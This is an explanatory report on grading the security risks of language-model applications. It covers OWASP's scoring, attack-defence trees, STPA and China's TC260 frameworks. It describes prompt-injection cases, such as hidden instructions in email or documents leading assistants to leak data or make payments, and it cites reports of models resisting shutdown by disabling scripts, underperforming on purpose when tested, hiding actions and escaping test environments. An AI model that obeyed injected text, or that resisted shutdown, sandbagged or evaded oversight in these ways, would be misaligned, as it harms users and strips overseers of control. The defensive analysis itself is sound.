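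The two kinds of evidence differ most on the top entry, prompt injection. Based on incidents alone, it would not be in the top ten, Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, and a company that catches a malicious email has little reason to publicise it. But the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried, and the incident data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

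Misinformation, by contrast, is among the most common problems in the incident records, yet the vote kept it in seventh place. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security-testing company Invicti, suggests that many teams still judge the risk by how people used language models in the past. The danger grows when an agent acts on a false answer before anyone has read it. Press coverage may also have inflated the number of recorded incidents.

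For models that act through tools and keep a memory, OWASP advises using its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, alongside this one (OWASP, 2025). The first risk on that list is attackers redirecting an agent's goals. The list also covers misused tools, stolen permissions, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another.

### Adding the agent to the score

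With its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), OWASP is trying to make a flaw's score reflect what the application can do. Huang (2026) announced the latest version, 0.8, in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP's reasoning is that the same flaw does more harm in an agent. It compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

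The assessor starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. In one of OWASP's worked examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the document store of a public-relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The ratings are these:

| Factor | What a full score of 1 means | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1 |
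| Tools | Has broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives plans and tools | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak limits | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can switch between roles or organisations' accounts | 0 |
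| Multi-agent | Works within a complex group of agents | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

They add up to 7.5. The agent's features then close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

The threat value is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated it and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because attackers need little work to use a demonstrated attack that is written in ordinary language. The mitigation value is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

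The poisoned document store has a CVSS score of 5.8 (medium), partly because the attacker needs privileged access. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. With no credit for safeguards, the final score is 8.9, the top of the high band.

The self-modification rating is doubtful. OWASP gives it full marks because retrieval changes the agent's context, but the employee altered the documents, and the agent did not rewrite any tools or code. A rating of 0 would lower the result to 8.4, which is still high.

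A more serious problem is that the formula raises almost every score. The first eight worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, and three are critical. Their AIVSS scores run from 8.9 to 10, and seven are critical. Such similar scores would give a security team with too many flaws to fix little help in deciding where to start. A flaw that does very little can also score high because of the agent's powers. With factors adding up to 7.5 and the default threat value, a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero gets an AIVSS score of 7.3, which is high. An assessor can lower the factor total by giving 0 to any feature that plays no part in the particular attack, and OWASP does this in some examples.

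All ten factors count equally, although OWASP's guidance names persistence, context and opacity as the most important for attacks on memory. OWASP also warns against averaging the scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4, since the scores are ordinal. But the formula itself adds and multiplies, so it has the same weakness as the weighted averages of Jia and colleagues. The project is working on a decision tree to use alongside the scores.

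AIVSS is more useful for deciding what to fix. If most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or independence, because patching the original flaw will barely lower the risk. For the public-relations agent, that could mean having a person approve each statement before it goes out.

The mitigation value then strongly affects the final grade. The value for strong safeguards, 0.67, lowers the poisoned document store's score to 5.9 and caps every flaw at 6.7, so none can be graded high or critical. OWASP calls this value provisional, to be revised as organisations report how well their safeguards work, and reserves it for safeguards that have been tested and hold under real conditions. An assessor who gave Copilot's three defences full credit based on their design alone would have graded the email flaw medium at most.

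## How can the model and its application be assessed together?

The email attack on Copilot needed both a weakness in the model, which followed instructions in text it should only have read, and an opening in the application, which let the data out. Testers often examine only one of these. A laboratory can measure how often a model follows hidden instructions, and a security team can list what an assistant is able to reach. An organisation that rates both the model and the application still has to combine the ratings, and the rule it chooses can change which product it repairs first.

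### Rules for combining two ratings

Suppose an assessor gives each of three products two scores from 1 to 5, one for how easily an attacker can mislead the model and one for how much damage the application could do.

| Product | Model | Application | Sum | Product of the two | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-off chatbot, easily misled model | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
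| Document search, average model | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Payments agent, fairly robust model | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

The document search ranks joint second if the assessor adds the scores, second if they multiply them, last if they take the higher score, and first if they take the lower. Each rule fits a different explanation of how the model and the application cause harm.

Adding suits harms that happen separately. If a company expects to lose £10,000 a year to wrong answers and £20,000 to stolen data, it expects to lose £30,000 a year, even if both tend to happen in the same month. But when a harm needs both a weak model and a powerful application, adding gives too much weight to a bad score on one side alone. For example, the sealed-off chatbot above can do almost no damage, but it gets the same total as the document search.

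Multiplying suits a harm that needs both. In terms of probability, the rule is:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

An assessor can easily get the second factor wrong by testing filters separately and multiplying their miss rates, which assumes that the misses are unrelated. Suppose an assistant's input and output filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks. If the misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If both filters use the same model and miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get past, ten times the assessor's estimate.

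Taking the higher score suits two alternative routes to the same harm, because an attacker will choose the easier one, but it ignores the other route. If each route works 10 per cent of the time and the attacker tries both, the chance of success is between 10 and 20 per cent, depending on how often both would work. When an attacker has to complete a series of steps, the lower score is suitable because the whole series can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. This rule is cautious, since the true chance may be much lower.

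A table can express any of these relationships, because its designer fills in each cell. For example, the designer could grade every agent that moves money as high risk, however robust its model. But the reasons for a grade are harder to see in a table, and the table can have the faults that Cox found in risk matrices. Assessors have long been able to choose between a matrix and multiplication. An appendix to a Chinese standard, the State Council Informatization Office's *Risk Assessment Specification for Information Security* (2007), covers both methods.

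The assessor can also write down the causal path to the harm and use it to choose the rule for each step. This takes longer, but other people can check the assumptions. It also avoids a difficulty in Jia and colleagues' scheme, which places each risk in one dimension before grading it, even though an attack like the one on Copilot depends on both.

### Describing the whole deployment

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang avoid grading the model by itself. They describe a deployment with six items:

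*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

*M* is the model, *C* is how the application assembles the text that the model reads, and *D* is the data it can reach. *T* is its tools and outside connections, *A* is the authority people have delegated to it, and *H* is human oversight and incident response. Two products with the same model can differ in any of the other five.

They then propose a priority score, *R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*), in which *D* now stands for the maturity of the defences:

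| Factor | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|
| Exposure (*E*) | How many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system |
| Attacker feasibility (*F*) | The knowledge, access and money an attack takes, and whether it works repeatedly |
| Impact (*I*) | Damage to secrecy, correctness, service, safety and privacy, and legal or reputational damage |
| Defence maturity (*D*) | Whether safeguards follow fixed rules, have passed tests, leave a record and withstand attackers who adapt |
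| Observability (*O*) | Whether the organisation can reconstruct what happened afterwards |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use *f* to show that the score depends on these five factors, but they do not specify how, so two assessors who agree on every factor can still reach different priorities. For example, a payments agent that reads only its owner's instructions has close to zero exposure but a large possible impact. Multiplying the factors would give it a low priority, while adding them would give it a medium one.

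Observability is the hardest factor to fit into a single score. Good records help a company find the cause of a fraudulent payment and perhaps recover the money, but they do not stop the payment. If *f* gave records the same weight as defences, a company could offset an agent's excessive permissions in the score by keeping thorough records.

The description is more useful than the score because it leads to specific questions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want a reviewer to ask which actions are irreversible, which text from strangers can reach the model, and whether the person approving an action sees an accurate preview of it. They find that the answers often suggest design changes, such as narrower permissions, and that these usually reduce risk more reliably than adding instructions to the prompt.

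### Attack-defence trees

An attack-defence tree can trace the causal path. It starts from an attacker's goal and divides it into the steps that lead there, with each defence attached to the step it makes harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew three such trees for a typical hospital assistant built on a language model. In their design, a web application takes questions from patients and clinicians, a hospital platform supplies health records, and a program called an orchestrator plans the work and calls outside tools such as translators. The attacker's three goals are to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records and block access to them.

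Each path in a tree has preconditions, which are things that must already have gone wrong, and an execution step, which is the attack itself. To inject a harmful prompt, for example, an attacker first needs control over something the model reads. Nagaraja and Bahsi match each step to a similar, publicly recorded software flaw and take over its exploitability score from CVSS. They then combine the scores by three rules:

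- If any one of several steps is enough, they take the highest score, because the attacker will choose the easiest.
- If the attacker needs all of several steps, they take the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.
- For a whole path, they take the lower of the scores for the preconditions and the execution.

They add impact only once, at the goal. A login is equally easy to steal whether the theft leads to a leaked record or to altered medical advice. Scoring damage at each step as well would count the same harm several times.

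The path for prompt injection shows how this works. An attacker who wants to change the assistant's medical advice has five ways to control what the model reads:

| Precondition | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Malware on a user's computer | 3.89 |
| Stolen user account | 2.84 |
| Malicious user | 2.84 |
| Intercepted connection | 2.22 |
| Stolen access key | 2.07 |

Any one of these is enough, so the preconditions score 3.89. The injection and the path also score 3.89. A serious loss of correctness adds an impact of 3.60, for a total of 7.5, which is high.

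Nagaraja and Bahsi then added defences, changed the affected scores and recalculated the path. They also rated the cost of each defence from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), based on engineering work, new infrastructure, daily operation and inconvenience to users.

| Defences | Preconditions | Injection | Path | Total | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5, high | – |
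| Tie each session to a known device | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5, medium | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3, medium | 2–3 |
| Clean the input, separate data from instructions and block attempts to override them | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9, medium | 1–3 |
| Harden all five preconditions and require human approval for high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3, medium | 2–4 |

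Tying sessions to known devices makes the malware route harder, but the attacker can steal an account instead, so the score falls by only one point. Input controls are a cheaper option if the hospital cannot change its wider infrastructure. The best investment depends on the attack path. When an attacker tampers with the orchestrator, restricting and checking the tasks the orchestrator may run lowers the total from 7.5 to 5.3, as much as hardening every precondition does.

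Human approval doesn't change the total in the last row, because the preconditions are already as hard as the injection and the rule takes the lower of the two scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage, because it shows a hospital when it would be paying twice for the same reduction, though they still recommend approval as a last safeguard. But the rule also doesn't count the benefit of a second barrier that catches attacks the first one misses. If two independent barriers each let 10 per cent of attacks through, together they let 1 per cent through, but taking the lower figure still gives 10 per cent.

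The trees are also poor at ranking the original dangers, because 13 of the 15 main paths score 7.5 before treatment. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose serious goals and systems that attackers can reach over a network, and they advise using the scores mainly to compare defences. They calculated those comparisons without testing the attacks on a real hospital system. For example, a stronger login lowers the score because they decided that it raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high. A hospital could try the attacks before and after installing the defences to check whether the defences rank in the same order in practice.

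The method also treats the injection as complicated if at least half the preconditions are complicated to achieve. This rule deserves caution because an attacker needs only one route, and making the other routes harder does not make that one harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count a tie as complicated, but this lowers the risk score. The rule does not affect the totals in the table, though it could affect those of another system.

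### From flaws to unsafe control

An attack-defence tree needs an attacker, so a chatbot that gives the wrong interval between two drugs without any attack has no place in it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method Leveson developed, does not require an attacker or even a broken part. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems that learn by trial and error, lists five steps:

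1. Name the losses to prevent, the dangerous states that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives orders to what and what feedback comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning orders that could put the system in a dangerous state.
4. Work out why each one might happen.
5. Write requirements that prevent them.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways. Take an office assistant whose emails need a person's approval:

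| What goes wrong with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The approver does not stop a message that contains confidential files |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | The approver accepts a message without opening the attachment |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The request for approval arrives after the message has gone |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Approval of one message remains valid for the rest of the day |

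A list of software flaws would include none of these, because the model, the mail program and the approval button may all work as their makers intended.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, which they based on documents published by real ones. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both change the company's code. One unsafe control action is for the safety team to shut down the agent only after it has produced something harmful. This could happen because the team noticed the problem but was waiting for permission to act, or because the warning was stuck in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with an agent.

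They also used a method of Hollnagel's that looks for ways ordinary work can gradually weaken a sound design. It found a good example of a risk that comes from the model and the application together. When the company upgrades the agent's model, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitoring is still set up for the old model. The new model and the monitoring may each have passed their own tests. In another example, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, and so tends to check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

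Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that these problems occur at any company, and they expect that other analysts would draw the system differently and find different hazards. They used a language model to suggest possible causes, and acknowledge that this can skew which causes an analyst considers. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools of this sort and finds hazards such as someone receiving by email a safety report that still has unresolved errors.

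STPA does not produce a grade. It looks at the worst case, and Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they had no data on how often such hazards occur. An organisation with many hazards and little money would therefore still need a way to rank them, but its list would include late decisions and missing feedback, which a table of model weaknesses leaves out.

The method can also lead directly to a safeguard. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) begins with an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and notifies people by email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. Although nobody has attacked the agent and every tool works as it should, the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague the reason.

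Doshi and colleagues start from what each person values, in this case privacy, and to prevent its loss they require that emails leave out private details. They turn this requirement into rules that software outside the model can enforce. The software blocks some actions, requires others, allows safe ones automatically and asks the user about the rest. For example, it can block private data from reaching the email tool and require a message to every participant after a change.

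They checked the design with Alloy, a program that searches a mathematical description of a system for violations. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. With them, it found none within the limits of the search, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than a low error rate, because the rules hold however often the model makes a mistake. But the check covered a description of an agent, not a working one. The rules also depend on correct labels, so if the calendar wrongly marks the appointment as public, the software will let the details through.

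### Two Chinese proposals

Two Chinese teams combine the model with its surroundings on very different scales. In *Construction of Safety Risk Assessment Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Li, Qi and Fang borrow a scheme from ecology, in which the harm that a stressor such as a pollutant does to a lake depends on its properties and on how much of it reaches the lake. (Qi and Fang also worked on the paper by Jia and colleagues.) Wei and colleagues start from the tasks and assets of a single business.

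| | Li, Qi and Fang | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they assess | Generative AI in a whole field, such as medicine | A model in a particular business setting |
| Three dimensions | Fidelity of the AI's output; its hold on society; the government's capacity to regulate it | Security capabilities; kinds of data the model handles; its role and interactions in the business |
| Trial | Medicine, by qualitative judgment | A question-answering model for power-grid dispatch |

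Li, Qi and Fang treat AI as the stressor. Its fidelity covers how accurately it reproduces existing knowledge, how well it reasons from that knowledge and how neutral its language is. The system's exposure depends on how widely people use AI, how much work they hand over to it and how carefully they check the results. Government capacity can reduce the harm, much as a healthy lake can recover from some pollution.

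In its medical example, "Risk classification and grading frameworks for large language models" gives extra weight to accurate knowledge, because a wrong dose can do permanent damage. According to the paper, few Chinese hospitals have formally adopted generative AI, but many doctors already use general chatbots for records, literature searches and even diagnosis. An assessor who counted only approved medical products would miss this informal use. The paper rates the government's capacity as moderate and concludes that medicine combines severe possible consequences with moderate exposure.

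Their most useful point is that the model and its application affect each other. People who find a system reliable tend to check it less. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and doctors catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 per cent of answers mislead them. A better model gets only 5 per cent wrong, but the doctors now trust it and catch only half the errors, so the share of answers that mislead them rises to 2.5 per cent. An assessor who rated the model and its users separately, assuming the doctors would stay equally careful, would have predicted a fall to 1 per cent.

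Li, Qi and Fang present the example as an illustration. They say that the framework still lacks large-scale testing and that its factors are hard to weight. The framework is more useful to a ministry deciding where to direct its attention than to a hospital choosing a product, because a hospital can do little about the government's capacity.

Wei and colleagues' approach is closer to what a buyer needs. It takes account of the model's role, so a model that answers a grid operator's questions would get a different assessment from one that sends orders to equipment. They also want assessors to consider how one fault could spread through connected business processes. They report that the trial in the power sector confirmed the method's completeness, accuracy and feasibility. However, a trial on one question-answering model is weak evidence for a method meant to cover many roles, and it does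 not test the more dangerous case of a model that can act.

### One model in three applications

An invented example brings these methods together. A company uses the same model in three products, and in each of them the model obeys one in 20 instructions hidden in the text it reads. The six-part description shows how the products differ:

| | Public chatbot | Internal document search | Email and payments agent |
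|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Same |
| Context | The user's own text | Questions and company documents, some from suppliers | Incoming email and invoices |
| Data | Nothing private | Confidential files | Mailboxes and supplier accounts |
| Tools | None | Search; the window also loads web images | Sending email, making payments |
| Authority | None | Reads what the user may read | Acts in the company's name |
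| Oversight | Monitoring for abuse | A log of searches | A weekly summary for staff |

The next step is to trace how a hidden instruction could cause harm. In the chatbot, it can only change an answer, so the impact is slight. In the document search, it can make the system send out confidential text in the address of a web image, much as in the Copilot attack. In the agent, it can trigger a payment to a criminal. The impact is serious in the last two cases.

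The attacker also gets different numbers of tries. Getting a document into the company's files and in front of the model is slow work, so suppose an attacker manages it ten times. Anyone can send the agent a thousand emails. If the model obeys each instruction with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance is about 40 per cent for the document search and almost 100 per cent for the agent. If the developer retrains the model so that it obeys only one instruction in 200, the chance falls to 5 per cent for the document search but is still 99 per cent for the agent.

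We can turn these figures into grades with the three-by-three table of Jia and colleagues, counting a chance above 50 per cent as frequent, 10 to 50 per cent as possible and anything lower as occasional. The company can retrain the model, limit the applications, or do both. For the document search, the limit stops the window from loading outside addresses. For the agent, the payment software accepts only accounts on a list that the agent cannot change, and a person must approve email to outsiders before it is sent. The worst remaining harms are a misleading answer to an employee and a wrong payment to a real supplier, both of medium impact.

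| Application | As built | Better model | Limits on the application | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Document search | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Email and payments agent | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Retraining lowers the grade of the document search because the attacker has few tries. It does not help the agent, because the attacker there can send more email. If a rule added a fixed score for the model to a score for each application, retraining would lower the totals for all three applications by the same amount.

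The grades cover only this weakness, so they can be lower than an overall rating, such as the medium priority that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give public chatbots.

Human approval of every payment would be a weaker defence than the list of approved accounts. A thousand hostile emails to the original model would produce about 50 fraudulent payment requests. An approver who caught nine in ten would let about five through, unless the first few requests led the company to stop the attack.

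A different weakness can reverse the risk ranking of the applications. Suppose the model sometimes gives the wrong waiting time between two drugs. The public chatbot is then the most dangerous of the three, because patients may follow its advice, while the payments agent will probably never get the question. The company therefore needs to grade each serious weakness in each application, rather than rely on one grade for the model and another for the product.

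## How does China grade AI risks?

Chinese regulators are building a scheme that gives each AI application one grade, from low risk to "extraordinarily major". TC260, the standards committee for cybersecurity, lists the kinds of risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has updated every September since 2024. TC260's draft national standard of July 2026 explains how to turn those risks into a grade, and its draft practice guide of January 2026 sets out what the organisations involved must do at each grade. None of these documents is law, but regulators often use such texts to judge whether a company has obeyed existing laws.

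### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reproduces it in English in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework sorts risks into two categories, which China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes as risks inherent in AI and risks from its misuse or abuse. Version 1.0 already listed the risk of an AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from humans. But SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that version 1.0 contained little on grading beyond the idea that AI systems should be graded.

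Version 2.0, dated 15 September 2025, added derivative risks, which are wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and heavy energy use. A chatbot that makes no mistakes and suffers no attacks can still put a call centre's staff out of work. Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels and three factors for choosing between them: where people use the application, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

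Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They highlight its new emphasis on open models, which anyone can download and modify, and on knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They are less impressed by some of the remedies, noting that TC260 proposed little more than better assessment for flaws that spread from open models into products built on them.

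TC260 published the current version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, 3.0, on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the work. Research institutes and companies helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026).

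### What version 3.0 covers

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three categories and gives agents a heading of their own. It does the same for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot or a vehicle. These are some of its main groups:

| Category | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Model | False output, unreliable safeguards, injected instructions, behaviour its developers did not expect |
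| Internal | Algorithm | Results that nobody can explain, bias, poor resistance to interference |
| Internal | Data | Poisoned data, unclear sources, faulty labels, defects in machine-made training data |
| Internal | Computing equipment and software | Stolen weights, backdoors in components, interrupted supplies of chips |
| Application | Agents | Excessive permissions, faulty plans, hijacked tools, contaminated memory |
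| Application | Embodied AI | Misread surroundings, injuries, emotional dependence, failures that spread through a group of machines |
| Application | Effects on cybersecurity | Easier attacks, outdated defences, attacks that an AI system starts by itself |
| Derivative | Society and environment | Effects on social structure, nature, culture and ethics; loss of human control |

TC260 counts injected instructions, backdoors and poisoned data as internal risks, whereas Jia and colleagues count them as application risks. TC260 also lists export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. A hospital can do little about those, but the list has to serve national policy as well as individual assessors.

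The entry on unexpected behaviour matters most for grading. TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, sometimes by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models detected that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to get a better score. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour makes safety tests less reliable. If a model behaves better in a test than in use, an assessor who relies on the test will grade its risk too low.

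Version 3.0 keeps version 2.0's principle on preventing loss of control, and the current wording closely follows President Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Forum. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 lists the same four measures in the same order. The principle therefore reflects political priorities as well as evidence from tests.

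### Grading something that keeps changing

TC260 divides an agent's risks by the part that fails. Someone may steal the agent's credentials, or its builder may give it too many permissions. The agent may misunderstand a request, or an attacker may change its goal. A tool may return contaminated data. The agent's memory may store something false, or leak something private, and affect every later task. An office assistant that sends email could fail in all these ways.

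Agents also get the longest of the framework's three appendices. In the Chinese edition, the risk management framework for agents takes nine pages, compared with three for the grading principles. *AI Governance Is Shifting from Answering to Executing* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists the stages of an agent's life that version 3.0 covers: design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool use, memory, output and shutdown. A Chinese policy document of May 2026 adds that an agent must not do more than its user has authorised, and proposes digital identities and a registration platform for agents.

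Huxiu gives a good reason to doubt that one grade per product is enough. The same agent can gain new powers over time. It may be able only to read email in the morning, then gain a tool for sending it in the afternoon, a connection to a company database the next day and access to payments a week later. Its actions on a single day can also differ in risk, since opening a weather page and paying a supplier five million yuan may each count as one use of a tool.

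The commentary therefore proposes that software outside the model check every action the agent takes. For example, a payment above 50,000 yuan would go to a person for approval. A company would still need a grade for the whole application to decide whether the agent should have access to payments at all.

### The draft grading standard

Ten days after it released version 2.0, TC260 called for organisations to help write a formal grading standard, according to Sheehan and Singer. The draft appeared on 15 July 2026. Its method has two stages, according to China Briefing, which is published by a firm that advises foreign companies in China.

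In the first stage, the developer or operator identifies the application's risks by considering its setting (such as finance or health care), its task (writing content, supporting a decision or controlling something without human help), and how capable and autonomous the AI is. An appendix lists risks in five domains: computer systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics.

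In the second stage, the assessor judges how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and gives it one of five levels. English translations of the levels differ:

| Level | Chinese | China Briefing | SESEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *di* | Low | Low |
| 2 | *yiban* | General | Moderate |
| 3 | *jiaoda* | Relatively serious | Considerable |
| 4 | *zhongda* | Major | Major |
| 5 | *tebie zhongda* | Extraordinarily major | Extremely serious |

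Version 3.0 of TC260's framework still grades by setting, intelligence and scale, while the draft standard uses the task instead of scale. A chatbot with forty users and one with forty million may therefore look the same in the first stage. The second stage has to account for the difference, because more users mean more chances of an error and more people it can harm.

Under the draft standard, an application's overall level is its highest individual risk level, so a single major risk makes it a major-risk application. In the weighted averages of Jia and colleagues, by contrast, low scores can offset a high one.

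Under this rule, one mistaken rating can raise the whole grade. Suppose an assessor has a 5 per cent chance of overrating each risk, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of overrating at least one is 23 per cent with five risks and 64 per cent with twenty. A careful assessor who lists more risks will therefore tend to give higher grades than a hasty one. The rule also ignores how risks accumulate, so an application with six relatively serious risks gets the same grade as an application with one.

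Severe but unlikely dangers are harder to grade. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that very advanced AI could escape human control. The think tank still ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. An assessor following the draft standard could likewise give such a risk a modest level, although TC260 has made loss of control one of its main concerns. The strictest-result rule would not correct this, because it only picks the highest of the levels the assessor has assigned.

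English sources probably give the wrong closing date for comments on the draft. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry for the standard both give 13 September 2027, and China Briefing remarks on the unusually long period of 14 months. But 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft appeared, so the year is most likely a mistake. A company that wants to comment should check TC260's own notice before planning around the later date.

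### A hospital chatbot, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' and nurses' questions about medicines. The setting is health care, and the task is decision support because people will act on the answers. The chatbot writes text and has no tools, so its autonomy is low.

The assessor then looks for risks in each of the five domains and judges their likelihood and severity. China Briefing's summary has no table for turning these two judgments into a level, so the levels here are invented to illustrate the method.

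| Domain | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer systems | An attacker takes over the chatbot, which has no link to other systems | Low | Low | Low |
| Information | It describes a drug's history wrongly | Medium | Low | General |
| Physical world | A patient takes two drugs too close together and the treatment fails | Medium | High | Major |
| Cognition | Nurses stop checking its answers | High | Medium | Relatively serious |
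| Ethics | Patients who write in a minority language get less helpful answers | Medium | Low | General |

The physical risk is the highest of the five, at level 4 (major), so the whole application is also level 4. Averaging the five levels would give 2.4, closer to general than to relatively serious, and would hide the one risk that could endanger a patient.

The hospital could instead restrict the chatbot to drafting leaflets, which a pharmacist corrects before any patient sees them. This changes the task from decision support to writing content and makes a wrong interval less likely to reach a patient. If the physical and cognitive risks both drop to general, so does the overall grade.

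It is less clear how much of that drop the hospital may claim. The change of task should count, because it is part of the classification. The pharmacist is a safeguard, and under the draft practice guide from TC260's secretariat, organisations grade an application before choosing its safeguards. That order suggests that the grade reflects risk without safeguards, so the pharmacist would not lower it. China Briefing, however, advises companies to design human oversight with a target level in mind, which makes sense only if oversight can lower the grade. The final standard needs to settle this, because otherwise two hospitals with identical chatbots could report different levels.

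### What the grade demands of an organisation

The practice guide requires every organisation that will build, deploy or run an application to have a security maturity level at least as high as the application's risk level. The guide's full title translates roughly as *AI Application Security Guidelines: General Principles*, and the January 2026 text is a draft for comment. During planning, the project's leaders list the organisations involved and assess how capable each one is of managing AI security at the stages it handles, which is what the guide means by maturity. An organisation that falls short must improve, or the project must replace it.

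If the original, level 4 version of the chatbot is built by a software company with a maturity of 5 and run by a hospital with a maturity of 3, the project fails the test. The company's extra level does not make up for the hospital's shortfall. The hospital can train staff and improve its procedures until it reaches level 4, have a more capable organisation run the service, or redesign the product so that its risk falls to level 3.

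This rule is the most practical idea in the Chinese documents. Many of the failures that sociotechnical researchers studied arose in the organisation around the machine, and the rule prevents a badly run service from getting a good grade just because its model is good. It also gives the hospital's managers a reason to care about the grade before they sign a contract.

Its weakness is that "at least as high" assumes the risk and maturity scales are comparable. A risk level describes how bad and how likely a harm is, while a maturity level describes an organisation's abilities, so a level 4 risk does not necessarily call for level 4 maturity. The guide refers readers to national standards for both scales, and the grading standard was still a draft six months later. Until organisations have used the two scales together, matching their numbers is a convention that somebody has to test against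 real incidents.

The guide recognises four roles but applies the maturity test to only two of them, those who build and deploy the application and those who run it. It does not test those who supply data or those who use the application. A supplier whose documents feed a company's search tool, or an untrained employee who uploads a file, can therefore introduce a hidden instruction without having their own maturity assessed.

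Small organisations may find the rule hard to meet. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and two large state-owned banks helped draft the guide, and companies of that size can probably reach a high level more easily than a county hospital. If replacing the operator is the cheapest way to comply, the rule could concentrate AI services in a few large companies.

Under the guide, the operator also repeats the security tests every year and whenever monitoring finds a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a marked change in the application's setting, intelligence or scale, the operator first tests whether the safeguards still work. If they do not, the project returns to the planning stage. Applications involved in major decisions also need tests of whether people can explain the results and whether the model contains a backdoor. Every application needs a named person with primary responsibility,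 and plans for humans to take control, restore an earlier version or shut the system down.

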